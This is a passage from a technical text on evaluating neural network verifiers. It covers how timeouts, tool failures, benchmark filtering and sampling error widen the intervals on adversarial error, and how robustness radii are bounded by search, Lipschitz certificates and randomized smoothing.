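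Asymmetric bounds made the most difference. Suppose a unit's input lies between −0.1 and 2. Several earlier verifiers, including the one by Dutta and colleagues, used a single large number for the size of both limits, which here would give a range of −2 to 2. The encoding stays exact, but its relaxation becomes much looser. When the input is 0, the real unit outputs 0, but the relaxation allows an output of up to about 0.1 with the true range and up to 1 with the symmetric one. With the looser relaxation, the solver has to examine many more cases to reach the same answer.

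With all its features enabled, the verifier had no timeouts, so it could give the network's exact adversarial error. With 3.00% of images timed out, it could have given only a range three percentage points wide for the same network and perturbations.

The table also shows why a paper needs to say which part of a run its time limit covers. Without asymmetric bounds, the average total time per image was 4,598 seconds, nearly four times the 1,200-second limit. The limit applied only to the final solve, so most of these runs did not count as timeouts.

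Differences between tools can be even larger. Kaulen, König and Hoos gave three branch-and-bound verifiers 600 seconds per query on the same hardware. For one fully connected digit classifier, α,β-CROWN settled 868 of 960 queries (90%), VeriNet 580 and Oval 430. Oval's results alone would therefore overstate how hard the network is to verify. The three were much closer on a small convolutional network, where α,β-CROWN settled 979 of 980 queries, VeriNet 931 and Oval 958.

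The ranking also changes with the type of query. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 queries on networks that are robust by construction, so the right answer is always "verified". In one group, the ReLUs come in pairs that are never both inactive, a fact that a relaxation loses when it treats each unit separately. With 600 seconds per query, PyRAT proved all 14 queries in this group, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. In another group, the allowed perturbation stops just short of the nearest counterexample. NeuralSAT proved the most queries in that group, 27 of 31, while PyRAT and α,β-CROWN each proved 19.

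### Choosing a time limit

Experimenters set time limits mostly by how much computing time they have available. Tjeng and colleagues stopped at 1,200 seconds to show what their verifier could do in a reasonable time. At VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark sets its limits, and the rules cap the total for all its queries at six hours. ACAS Xu has 186 queries, which leaves 116 seconds for each. Kaulen and colleagues note in their report on the 2025 competition that the original runs on these queries took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

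Under this cap, adding queries to a benchmark shortens the time available for each one. The competition's sentence-classification benchmark has 1,080 queries and allows 20 seconds per query. A benchmark built on VGGNet16, a large image classifier, has only 18 queries. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 time budget for it that works out to 20 minutes per query. Some proposers choose short limits on purpose. In 2026, the developers of the verifier CORA gave their benchmark an average of 30 seconds per query to encourage fast verification.

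A time limit also means little unless a paper states the hardware. VNN-COMP teams choose among machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the others have fewer processors and a GPU. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) allowed 3,600 seconds but gave each tool only one processor core and limited the tools that run without a GPU to 3 GB of memory.

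A longer time limit does not always settle many more queries. To compare tools at equal cost, König also ran the GPU tools with their limit cut from 3,600 seconds to about 77. One of them, BaDNB, settled 1,188 of 2,500 queries on digit classifiers with the full hour and 1,171 with the shorter limit. More time was unlikely to help with the rest, because BaDNB had mostly failed on them for technical reasons, such as network structures it did not support.

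### Unresolved queries that are not timeouts

A single count of unresolved queries can mislead because it combines timeouts with other failures. In König's tests, VeriNet left 1,659 of 2,500 queries about classifiers of small colour images unresolved. Only 59 of these were timeouts. Another 200 ran out of memory, and 1,400 ended in other errors, which König found were mostly undefined or related to network structure. Some of these errors came from the common interface König used to run the tools, so VeriNet's own version might have avoided them.

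Removing one limit can also expose another. The verifier nnenum ran out of memory on 746 of the 2,500 digit queries. When König gave it 30 GB instead of 3, the memory failures disappeared, but it timed out on 667 queries, so the extra memory settled only about 80 more.

A run's stopping time can help tell these failures apart. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verifiers on program code that implements neural networks, with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive answers arrived near the limit, as expected of timeouts. Almost a third arrived within the first few seconds, which suggests that many tools had rejected the query and that a longer limit would not have helped.

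### A timeout is a censored running time

In statistics, a measurement is censored when the observer knows only that it exceeds some value. A timeout at 1,200 seconds is censored because it shows only that the query needs more than 1,200 seconds with a particular tool, machine and configuration.

Time limits make average running times hard to interpret. König counts an unsolved query at the full 3,600 seconds, a common convention. For BaBSB, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs without a GPU, the average over 1,913 digit queries was 3,241 seconds. But BaBSB solved only 358 of them, and the other 1,555 contribute about 2,926 seconds of the average. The average therefore depends more on the limit than on the tool, and a longer limit would probably raise it. A graph of the share of queries solved by each point in time, which König also provides, avoids this problem. So does the median, if the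 tool solves more than half of the queries.

Some runs stop before the time limit. Kaulen, König and Hoos trained classifiers to predict, every 10 seconds, whether a run would end in a timeout. If the prediction was confident enough, their method stopped the run and recorded the query as unknown. On average this used 36% of the original time and settled almost as many queries. For α,β-CROWN on a set of vision-transformer queries, it cut the total running time from about 42 GPU hours to 2 and kept all 251 answers.

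On a small convolutional network, however, the method kept α,β-CROWN from solving 10 queries that it would otherwise have solved. Anyone using such a method should record when each run actually stopped, since a query abandoned after 10 seconds has been tested much less than one that ran for 600.

### Do unresolved queries tend to be verified or violated?

Many properties whose queries time out are probably true. Troxell and colleagues note that attacks often expose a non-robust network quickly, whereas a proof of robustness has to cover every input. Queries with easy violations are therefore resolved early. But attacks miss some counterexamples, so queries about false properties can also remain unresolved.

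A timeout looks the same whether the solver missed a proof or a violation, and benchmarks with known answers show that both occur. Every property in the queries built by Troxell and colleagues holds, so every timeout on them is a missed proof. The competition's SoundnessBench queries contain only false properties, with counterexamples that the designers hid from standard attacks, so every timeout there is a missed violation.

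For ordinary networks, rerunning a large set of timed-out queries with a much longer limit would be the direct way to find out how many are robust, but published studies of this kind are hard to find. The existing evidence is indirect. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier timed out on 372 images that an incomplete verifier proved robust. These images are a biased sample because the incomplete verifier could only prove robustness, not identify violations.

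König's results also allow a comparison between what the tools without GPU support settled together and what the GPU tools settled together on the same queries.

| 2,500 queries on each type of ReLU network | Verified | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, tools without a GPU | 1,744 | 169 |
| Digits, GPU tools | 2,180 | 128 |
| Colour images, tools without a GPU | 26 | 946 |
| Colour images, GPU tools | 102 | 2,262 |

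The GPU tools' additional answers were "verified" on the digit networks and overwhelmingly "violated" on the colour-image networks. Many of the colour-image queries had failed because of errors, so these results don't isolate what happens to timeouts. But they suggest that whether an unresolved query turns out to be verified or violated depends on the network and the size of the perturbation, and that no single rule would work for all unresolved queries.

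Leaving timeouts out of the results can make them misleading, even when there are few timeouts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on finding the parts of a network that account for its behaviour, allowed 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and reported robustness only for cases that the verifier settled. In its main results, it reported timeout rates of 1% to 1.6% on three image datasets and 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing network. If 90% of the settled cases were robust and 5% of all cases timed out, the true share of robust cases among all cases could be between 85.5% and 90.5%.

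## From single verdicts to an error rate for a test set

A verifier answers one query at a time, but papers usually report a single figure for a whole test set. If some queries are unresolved, the results give only a range for that figure.

### The interval

In a test set of N images, let V be the number that the network misclassifies without any perturbation or for which the verifier finds a counterexample. Misclassified images count towards V because the unperturbed image is itself an allowed input. Let U be the number of unresolved images. The verifier has proved robustness for the remaining N − V − U.

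If k of the unresolved images have counterexamples, the adversarial error is (V + k)/N. Nobody knows k, but it lies between 0 and U, so

V/N ≤ adversarial error ≤ (V + U)/N.

The width of this interval is U/N, the unresolved share, so the error is exact only when U = 0. Adversarial accuracy lies between (N − V − U)/N and (N − V)/N. Most papers call the lower bound verified or certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier has proved robustness.

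Dropping the unresolved images from the count gives V/(N − U). This figure always falls inside the interval, but it is accurate only if counterexamples are as common among the unresolved images as among the resolved ones, and there is usually no evidence for that.

The interval also depends on every verdict being right. Enough false "verified" answers would push the upper bound below the true error.

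### Five digit classifiers

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to find the exact adversarial error of classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. These were their results at ε = 0.1:

| Network | Error without perturbation | Unresolved images | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPd-CNN-B | 1.19% | 1 | 2.73% to 2.74% |
| LPd-CNN-A | 1.89% | 0 | 4.38% |
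| Adv-CNN-A | 0.96% | 300 | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| Adv-MLP-B | 4.02% | 0 | 9.74% |
| SDPd-MLP-A | 4.18% | 1,645 | 14.36% to 30.81% |

Each network's name starts with its training method. LPd networks were trained against a linear relaxation, SDPd networks against a semidefinite one, and Adv networks on adversarial examples found by PGD. CNN networks are convolutional and MLP networks are fully connected.

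LPd-CNN-A and Adv-CNN-A have the same design, but the results do not show which training method made the more robust network. LPd-CNN-A has the lower upper bound, 4.38% compared with 7.21%, but the true error of Adv-CNN-A could be as low as 4.21%, which would make it slightly better. Adv-CNN-A is the more robust network if fewer than 17 of its 300 unresolved images have counterexamples, and the less robust one if more than 17 do.

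Two networks can sometimes be ranked even when one has a wide interval. The verifier left 1,645 images unresolved for SDPd-MLP-A, but that network is certainly less robust than Adv-MLP-B on this test set, because the lower bound on its error rate, 14.36%, is above Adv-MLP-B's upper bound of 9.74%. In general, one network is certainly more robust than another on a test set if its upper bound is below the other's lower bound. When the intervals overlap, either order is possible.

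### Verified accuracy also measures how easy a network is to verify

Verified accuracy equals adversarial accuracy minus the share of images that are robust but unproved. It can therefore rise because the network became more robust, or because the verifier finished more proofs.

ReluSplitter, a method that supplied one of the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks, separates these two causes. Ladner and colleagues describe it as rewriting a network into one that computes the same function but has fewer stable units. The two networks therefore have the same adversarial error, but the rewritten one is harder to verify, so a verifier with a time limit could easily report a lower verified accuracy for it.

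Many of SDPd-MLP-A's weights were close to zero, so Tjeng and colleagues made the network easier to verify by setting the smallest ones to exactly zero and rescaling the rest. In each altered version, they zeroed a quarter of the output layer's weights and a varying share of the hidden layer's.

| Hidden-layer weights set to zero | Error without perturbation | Unresolved | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
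| None (original network) | 4.18% | 16.45% | 14.36% to 30.81% |
| 50% | 4.22% | 10.65% | 14.60% to 25.25% |
| 80% | 4.22% | 3.23% | 15.03% to 18.26% |
| 90% | 4.93% | 0.79% | 17.97% to 18.76% |

With 80% of the hidden weights removed, verified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, but the verifier also found counterexamples for more images, 15.03% instead of 14.36%. The whole improvement in verified accuracy came from fewer timeouts, so it does not show that the network became more robust. The true error may have gone up or down.

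The choice of solver has a similar effect. Tjeng and colleagues verified LPd-CNN-A again with two open-source solvers in place of Gurobi. Cbc gave an interval of 4.30% to 4.82%, and GLPK gave 3.50% to 7.30%. Both intervals contain the exact value of 4.38%. If one group had verified LPd-CNN-A with GLPK and another had verified Adv-CNN-A with Gurobi, their upper bounds would have been 7.30% and 7.21%, and LPd-CNN-A would have wrongly appeared to have the higher error.

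### The same problem in current results

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both numbers needed for an interval. It introduces AD-CERT, a training method that uses distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). AD-CERT's teacher has been trained on adversarial examples. The method combines imitation of the teacher's outputs with a loss based on interval arithmetic, which makes the student easier to verify. The paper compares AD-CERT with RSLAD-CERT, a variant that also imitates the teacher on unperturbed images, and with CC-DIST, an earlier method that imitates the teacher's internal features.

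For each network they give the accuracy verified with α,β-CROWN and the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. These two figures are the ends of the interval. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour images with 10 and 200 classes respectively.

| Adversarial accuracy | AD-CERT | RSLAD-CERT | CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 65.20% to 68.38% | 64.36% to 68.27% | 59.80% to 69.97% |
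| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 35.60% to 36.46% | 35.19% to 36.50% | 34.55% to 35.69% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 27.68% to 30.68% | 27.14% to 30.90% | 23.57% to 32.66% |

The table supports the claim by Melis and colleagues that AD-CERT has the highest verified accuracy in every row, by up to 5.40 percentage points over CC-DIST. This does not imply that AD-CERT's networks are more robust, because all the intervals within each row overlap. In the first and third rows, CC-DIST has the lowest verified accuracy but the highest accuracy under attack, so its interval contains both of the others.

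Some intervals overlap so little that the ranking is hardly in doubt. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the intervals for AD-CERT and CC-DIST overlap by only 0.09 percentage points. With 10,000 test images, CC-DIST could be the more robust of the two only if at least 106 of its 114 unsettled images are robust and at most 8 of AD-CERT's 86 are. This is possible but very unlikely.

The teachers are an extreme case. The CIFAR-10 teacher at ε = 2/255 had 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than any student in the first row. Melis and colleagues list its verified accuracy as approximately zero because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds each. So the teacher may be more robust than all its students or less robust than all of them. For the MNIST student at ε = 0.1, verified accuracy is 98.53% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 98.55%, so its robust accuracy is known almost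 exactly.

A table in the VNN-COMP 2026 report gives verified accuracy and the number of timeouts, so a reader can compute the same kind of interval. The report's benchmark on certified training uses six networks, each of which α,β-CROWN had checked on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the convolutional network CNN-7 had a verified accuracy of 66.04% and 658 timeouts, and a wider version had 60.28% and 1,433 timeouts. If every other unverified image was misclassified or had an adversarial example, the adversarial accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62% for CNN-7 and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider network. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its verified accuracy is almost six points lower. The intervals also overlap within each of the other two pairs of networks in the table.

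A good argument for reporting verified accuracy anyway is that someone who needs a guarantee gets no benefit from robustness that nobody can prove. Being easy to verify is therefore an advantage. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, go further and recommend that researchers aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of raising time limits to verify robustness on a few more images.

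They also found that comparisons between training methods were not very sensitive to the time limit. For each method, they looked for the networks with the best trade-offs between ordinary and verified accuracy. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the same set of best networks. For one method at ε = 2/255, it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds. This supports using shorter limits to rank methods by verified accuracy, but it gives little information about the images that time out under both limits, which decide a ranking by robustness.

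Their work also shows why a single row per method can mislead. Most of these training methods have settings that trade ordinary accuracy for verified accuracy, and earlier papers usually reported one setting each. With more systematic tuning, two older methods did much better than previously reported, and no method was best across the range of trade-offs.

### Pooling several verifiers

Sound results from different tools can be combined image by image. An image is robust if at least one sound verifier proves it robust, and not robust if any tool or attack finds a genuine counterexample. Only images that no tool or attack settles remain in U.

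Combining results from two verifiers lowers the upper bound on the adversarial error of SDPd-MLP-A. The incomplete verifier based on the semidefinite relaxation had proved an upper bound of 34.77%, which is worse than the 30.81% that Tjeng and colleagues obtained, but it had also certified 372 of the images that timed out. Counting those as verified reduces U from 1,645 to 1,273 and the upper bound from 30.81% to 27.09%.

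This calculation needs results for individual images. A reader with only the totals can only take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, which here would leave the upper bound at 30.81%. Combining totals can still give a tighter interval, though. For LPd-CNN-A, GLPK's interval was 3.50% to 7.30%, but the lower bound of 4.11% from PGD and the upper bound of 5.82% from an earlier proof method had already given a tighter one.

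König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, measured how much verifiers differ in the queries they settle. They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier papers and tried to verify 100 images on each. The table below covers the ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, with one hour per query. "Settled" includes both verified and violated queries.

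| 2,500 queries on each type of network | Best single tool | At least one tool | Every tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five tools without a GPU | 1,799 | 1,913 | 42 |
| Digits, three GPU tools | 2,247 | 2,308 | 948 |
| Colour images, five tools without a GPU | 915 | 972 | 0 |
| Colour images, three GPU tools | 2,332 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

In every row, pooling settled more queries than the best single tool, by between 32 and 114. The last column is low partly because of software errors like those described earlier. For example, the verifier Neurify rejected many digit networks because of the shape of their input. The reason a tool failed to settle a query doesn't matter for pooling.

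The tool that settles the most queries may not add the most to a pool of tools. β-CROWN settled 2,247 digit queries, more than either of the other GPU tools, but almost none that both of the others had missed. BaDNB settled only 1,188 but accounted for 31% of the queries that only one tool could settle.

Running several tools takes more computing time, so König and colleagues also compared two tools running for 1,800 seconds each with one tool running for 3,600. Using two tools gave modest gains. On the digit networks, VeriNet and nnenum together settled 1,817 queries, against 1,799 for VeriNet alone. On the colour-image networks, Neurify and VeriNet together settled 963, against 915 for Neurify alone.

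One unsound tool can lower the pooled upper bound below the true error, and adding tools raises the chance that one is wrong. In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from 8 of the 13 tools. SobolBox is unsound by design because it estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes its "unsat" (verified) answers as high-confidence but unsound. A pool can use SobolBox's counterexamples once someone has checked them, but it should leave out its "unsat" answers.

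### Sampling error is a separate problem

So far the interval has described the error on a particular set of test images. LPd-CNN-A's adversarial error on those 10,000 images is exactly 4.38%. Most readers want to know how the network would do on other images of the same kind, and even an exact result on the test set is only an estimate of that.

If the test images are independent random draws from a larger population, the number that fall into any category follows a binomial distribution. A share p measured on N images then has a 95% margin of about

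1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

For LPd-CNN-A this is 0.4 percentage points, so the error in the wider population is probably between 4.0% and 4.8%.

When some images are unresolved, each end of the interval needs its own margin. For Adv-CNN-A, subtracting 0.39 points from the lower end of 4.21% and adding 0.51 points to the upper end of 7.21% widens the interval to about 3.8% to 7.7%. There is roughly a 2.5% chance that the lower end is too high and the same chance that the upper end is too low, so the widened interval contains the population's adversarial error with a probability of at least about 95%.

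Here the unresolved images contribute 3 points to the width and sampling contributes about 0.9. Sampling contributes more when there are fewer images. At the same rates, a sample of 200 images would contain about 8 that are misclassified or violated and 6 that are unresolved. The interval for the sample would still be 3 points wide, from 4% to 7%, but the margins would extend it to about 1.3% to 10.5%. The simple formula is unreliable for such small counts, and the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 2.0% to 11.4%. Settling all 6 unresolved images would remove only about a third of the total width.

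More computing time per image and more images therefore solve different problems. Small samples are common because verification is slow. Verifying Adv-CNN-A took an average of 136 seconds per image on the machine that Tjeng and colleagues used. At that rate, the full test set would take almost 16 days, and 200 images would take less than 8 hours.

*Veriphi* (2026) describes a typical compromise, with 512 randomly chosen test images for each perturbation size and a limit of 60 seconds per image. A sample of that size has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points at a verified accuracy of 90% and 4.3 points at 50%. Melis and colleagues used 10 images for each teacher, which gives a much less precise estimate. If those images were a random sample, a result of 0 out of 10 would still be compatible with a verified accuracy of about 25%.

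Margins also matter for small differences between methods. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Melis and colleagues report a verified accuracy of 35.84% for AD-CERT in their main results, against a published figure of 35.52% for CC-DIST. The margin on each is about 0.9 points. Comparing the two margins is too strict a test because both networks were tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired comparison uses only the images on which the two results differ. The difference here is 32 images, which would exceed the 95% margin only if the results differed on fewer than about 270 of the 10,000 images. That seems unlikely for two separately trained networks that each misclassify nearly half of the test set, so the difference could easily be noise.

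None of these margins is valid if researchers used the test images to choose the network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos note that tuning on the test set seems to be common in certified training. They did the same so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, then repeated the tuning for CIFAR-10 with images held out from the training set. The networks chosen with held-out images always did worse on the test set than those tuned on it. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well networks from certified training perform on new images. A binomial margin does not include this error, and testing more images from the same set would not remove it.

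### Why a competition's solved share is not an accuracy

In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 queries, or 80%, on a benchmark of classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images in 100 classes. This percentage does not measure how robust the classifiers are, although competition results look much like test-set results.

The simpler reason is that "settled" includes violations. Of those 160 answers, 127 were "verified" and 33 were "violated", and both count equally towards the score. A network with an easy-to-find counterexample for every image would have a solved share of 100%.

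The other reason is that benchmark organisers choose images to test verifiers, so they remove the easy ones. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. To see the effect of this kind of filter, suppose that a test set has 1,000 images, and that the benchmark leaves out those that the network misclassifies and those that are easy to verify.

| Images | Whole test set | Filtered benchmark |
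|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without perturbation | 300 | removed |
| Easy to verify | 500 | removed |
| Violated | 100 | 100 |
| Verified with a longer search | 60 | 60 |
| Unresolved | 40 | 40 |
| Share settled | 96% | 80% |
| Share verified | 56% | 30% |

The network's adversarial accuracy is between 56% and 60%. Neither percentage from the filtered benchmark is close to that range, and readers can't calculate the range from them without knowing how many images the filter removed.

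Filtering can distort the result in the other direction. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark leaves out images that a simple method can verify and images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts finds a counterexample. It keeps 100 images for each of two networks, and α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the 200, or 61.5%. This can't be the networks' average adversarial accuracy, because on average they classify only 61.0% of unperturbed images correctly (59.78% and 62.21%).

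The queries in the certified-training benchmark were chosen by running time, and many slow ones were included deliberately. Queries on which α,β-CROWN had timed out make up 30% of the benchmark but 5% of the 60,000 queries the benchmark was drawn from. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the benchmark in the competition, whereas it had settled 95% of the full set with a longer time limit.

Many evaluations include only images that the network classifies correctly, and even this mild filter changes what a percentage means. LPd-CNN-A is robust on 97.5% of those images but on 95.6% of the whole test set. Multiplying the first figure by the network's ordinary accuracy, here 98.11%, gives the second, provided the correctly classified images were not filtered in any other way.

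## Bounds on how far an input can safely be perturbed

The robustness radius is the distance from an input to the nearest counterexample, so every smaller perturbation is safe. It shows how close each image came to passing or failing, which an error rate at a fixed ε does not. Tjeng and colleagues call it the minimum adversarial distortion, and others call it the "critical ε" or "adversarial radius".

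For the small network h from earlier, the property is that h stays below 0.4, and the starting input is x = 0. There h is 0, and it first reaches 0.4 at x = 0.4, so the radius is 0.4. The input x = 0.45 also breaks the property, which shows that the radius is at most 0.45. A proof covering every x from −0.3 to 0.3 shows that the radius is at least 0.3.

The guarantee for a radius is the lower bound, whereas for an error rate or a worst-case output it is the upper bound. An upper bound on a radius is only a distance at which a failure is already known. Someone who treated the upper bound of 0.45 as a safe distance would accept inputs that fail.

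A mixed-integer solver can search for the radius directly. Tjeng and colleagues use one to minimise the distance to a valid input that the network misclassifies. If the solver stops early, its proved lower bound is a safe distance, while the incumbent, the closest misclassified input found so far, gives only an upper bound on the radius.

### Searching over ε when a query times out

Many verifiers only check a fixed ε, so users find the radius by running them repeatedly with different values. This works because a proof at one ε covers every smaller ε, and a counterexample at one ε remains a counterexample at every larger ε. A binary search can therefore halve the remaining range with each query that returns a proof or a counterexample.

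Suppose a verifier proves robustness at 0.02, times out at 0.03 and finds a counterexample at 0.04. The radius lies between 0.02 and 0.04. A program that handles only two outcomes must count the timeout as either a proof or a counterexample, and either choice can produce a false exact value.

- If the timeout counts as a violation, the program goes on to search between 0.02 and 0.03. Suppose the true radius is 0.034. The verifier may then prove the queries at 0.025, 0.0275 and so on, and the search closes in on 0.03 from below. The reported radius of 0.03 is a valid lower bound, but it is not the exact value.
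- If the timeout counts as verified, the program searches between 0.03 and 0.04. Suppose the true radius is 0.026. The verifier may find counterexamples at 0.035, 0.0325 and so on, and the search closes in on 0.03 from above. The program again reports 0.03, but now there are counterexamples inside the distance it calls safe.

Either way, the "radius" is just the ε at which the verifier ran out of time.

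To fix this, the search should store both the largest ε proved safe and the smallest distance to a counterexample found so far. A timeout should change neither number. After a timeout at 0.03, the search can try 0.025 and 0.035, which may be easier. It should also measure how far each counterexample is from the original image. One found by the query at 0.04 may be only 0.036 away, which would lower the upper bound to 0.036 without another query.

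### How far certified radii can fall short

Tjeng and colleagues compared exact radii with certified lower bounds on 100 MNIST images and found that incomplete methods could certify less than half of the true safe distance. The networks were small, with two or three hidden layers of 20 units, and were not trained to be robust. The network had to assign each counterexample to a chosen wrong class, so the distances are at least as large as the ordinary radius, which allows any wrong class. The solver finished every search, so the exact values could serve as a reference for four incomplete methods.

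The figure is an average for the best of the four, with the same limit on every pixel. At that rate, a network robust to perturbations of 0.1 would be certified only to about 0.05. The shortfall was larger for the deeper networks.

These methods, from 2017 and 2018, computed one relaxation and did not split it, so the result is weak evidence of what current tools achieve. But it shows that ranking networks by certified radius, like ranking them by verified accuracy, can give the wrong order.

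### The radius across many inputs

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, estimated the radius for many images per network and studied how it varies. The resulting distribution gives the share of images that are robust at each ε, so nobody has to choose a single ε in advance.

Their main experiment used 12 fully connected MNIST classifiers from earlier verification studies. For each classifier, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped those the network misclassified, leaving 2,301 network-image pairs. They searched over 200 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with an hour of processor time per query.

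The search ran two queries at once. If the verifier proves the query with the larger ε or finds a counterexample for the smaller one, the other query is no longer needed. On the training images, running two queries at once instead of one cut the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but used about a quarter more processor time.

The distributions showed that the choice of ε can decide which network looks more robust. At ε = 0.012, a common choice in earlier work, the network net was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At ε = 0.04 the order reversed, with 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024.

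The radius also depends on the combination of image and network. If one network tolerates large changes to an image, another often does too, but the rank correlation between networks averaged only 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. For any one network, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of radii for training and test images.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could make it possible to judge a network from fewer images. The evidence is limited, because a test on about 100 images can miss moderate departures from the curve. When the researchers tried a further 400 training images on some of the networks, the test no longer supported a log-normal shape. They attribute this to how the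 test behaves on large samples of discrete values, but it could also be that the log-normal curve is only a good approximation. Even a curve that fits well cannot guarantee the radius of an unverified image.

#### What timeouts did to the distributions

Bosman and colleagues handle timeouts conservatively. They use the largest ε with a proof of robustness as a lower bound on the radius and the smallest ε with a counterexample as an upper bound. The difference between these bounds is the verification gap. Even when every query succeeds, the gap is one search step wide.

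This hardly mattered on the 12 networks, where a timeout, memory failure or other error fell between the two bounds in only 61 of the 2,301 cases (2.7%). It mattered much more for larger networks and for networks trained on adversarial examples. The table gives results on test images; GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

| Network | Training | Images with an unresolved query inside the gap | Average gap | One step |
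|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (relu_4_1024) | ordinary | 19% | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, fully connected (relu_4_1024) | PGD | 31% | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, convolutional (convMedG) | ordinary | 78% | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, convolutional (convMedG) | PGD, up to 0.3 | 100% | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | ordinary | 85% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | PGD | 100% | 0.048 | 0.004 |

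For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, 62% of the test images had no resolved query at any ε. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis. They explain that queries are hardest when ε is close to the radius, where a binary search spends most of its time.

The share of unresolved queries is a poor measure of lost precision. PGD training raised that share from 19% to 31% on relu_4_1024, but the average gap stayed at 0.003. The average lower bound rose from 0.073 to 0.290, so timeouts cannot explain the improvement.

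Adding the average gap to the average lower bound gives an upper bound on the average radius. For convMedG with ordinary training, the average radius is between 0.127 and 0.143. With PGD training up to 0.3, it is between 0.288 and 0.324, which is clearly better. With PGD training up to 0.1, it is between 0.133 and 0.186, which overlaps with the range for ordinary training, so the slightly higher lower bound is not enough to establish an improvement.

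### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz constant can be used to bound the radius without any search. A quantity has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the quantity by more than L·d. If the correct class leads a rival by a margin M, and L is a Lipschitz constant for that lead, the lead cannot disappear at a distance less than M/L. The smallest value of M/L over all rival classes is a lower bound on the radius.

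*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes checking, at a fixed ε, whether M > L·ε for every rival. The check takes milliseconds per image once L is known, so users can certify whole test sets. The distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

L must be an upper bound on the network's true sensitivity, because a value that is too low would overstate the radius. Certifiers usually build L from the spectral norm of each layer, which is the most the layer's weights can stretch a vector. Software can only approximate these norms. As Murray points out, power iteration approaches them from below and Gram iteration from above, so Gram iteration is the appropriate choice for a certificate.

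Overestimating L is safe, but it shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. The steepest slope of h is 1, so L = 1. At x = 0 the property h < 0.4 holds with a margin of 0.4, and the certificate gives 0.4/1 = 0.4, which is the exact radius. Multiplying the norms of the two layers instead gives L = √2 × √5 ≈ 3.16, which reduces the certified radius to about 0.13.

Even the best possible constant can give a loose result, because it is set by the steepest part of the network. At x = −1, h is also 0 and the nearest counterexample is still x = 0.4, so the radius is 1.4. But the certificate with L = 1 again gives 0.4, because it does not use the fact that h is flat for negative x. These certificates hold in exact arithmetic, and rounding needs separate treatment.

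### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also produces a radius, but it applies to a modified classifier and holds only with a stated confidence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the standard version for networks too large for the verifiers of the time.

Smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of the image. The certificate applies only to g and does not rule out a counterexample to f very close to the same image. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, likewise describes smoothing as turning the model into a new classifier, which is then certified.

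#### Where the radius comes from

Suppose f returns class A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than one half. If an adversary moves x by a distance d, the noisy copies move with it, and we want to know how small the share of A could become.

Nothing is known about f except p. In the worst case, f returns another class on the points whose likelihood increases by the largest factor when the cloud moves. These are the points farthest along the direction of the move, so the worst boundary is a plane perpendicular to that direction.

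Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a share p of the original cloud to fall on A's side, the plane must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original centre. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − d from the new centre, so the share of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is above one half exactly when d < σΦ⁻¹(p). The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

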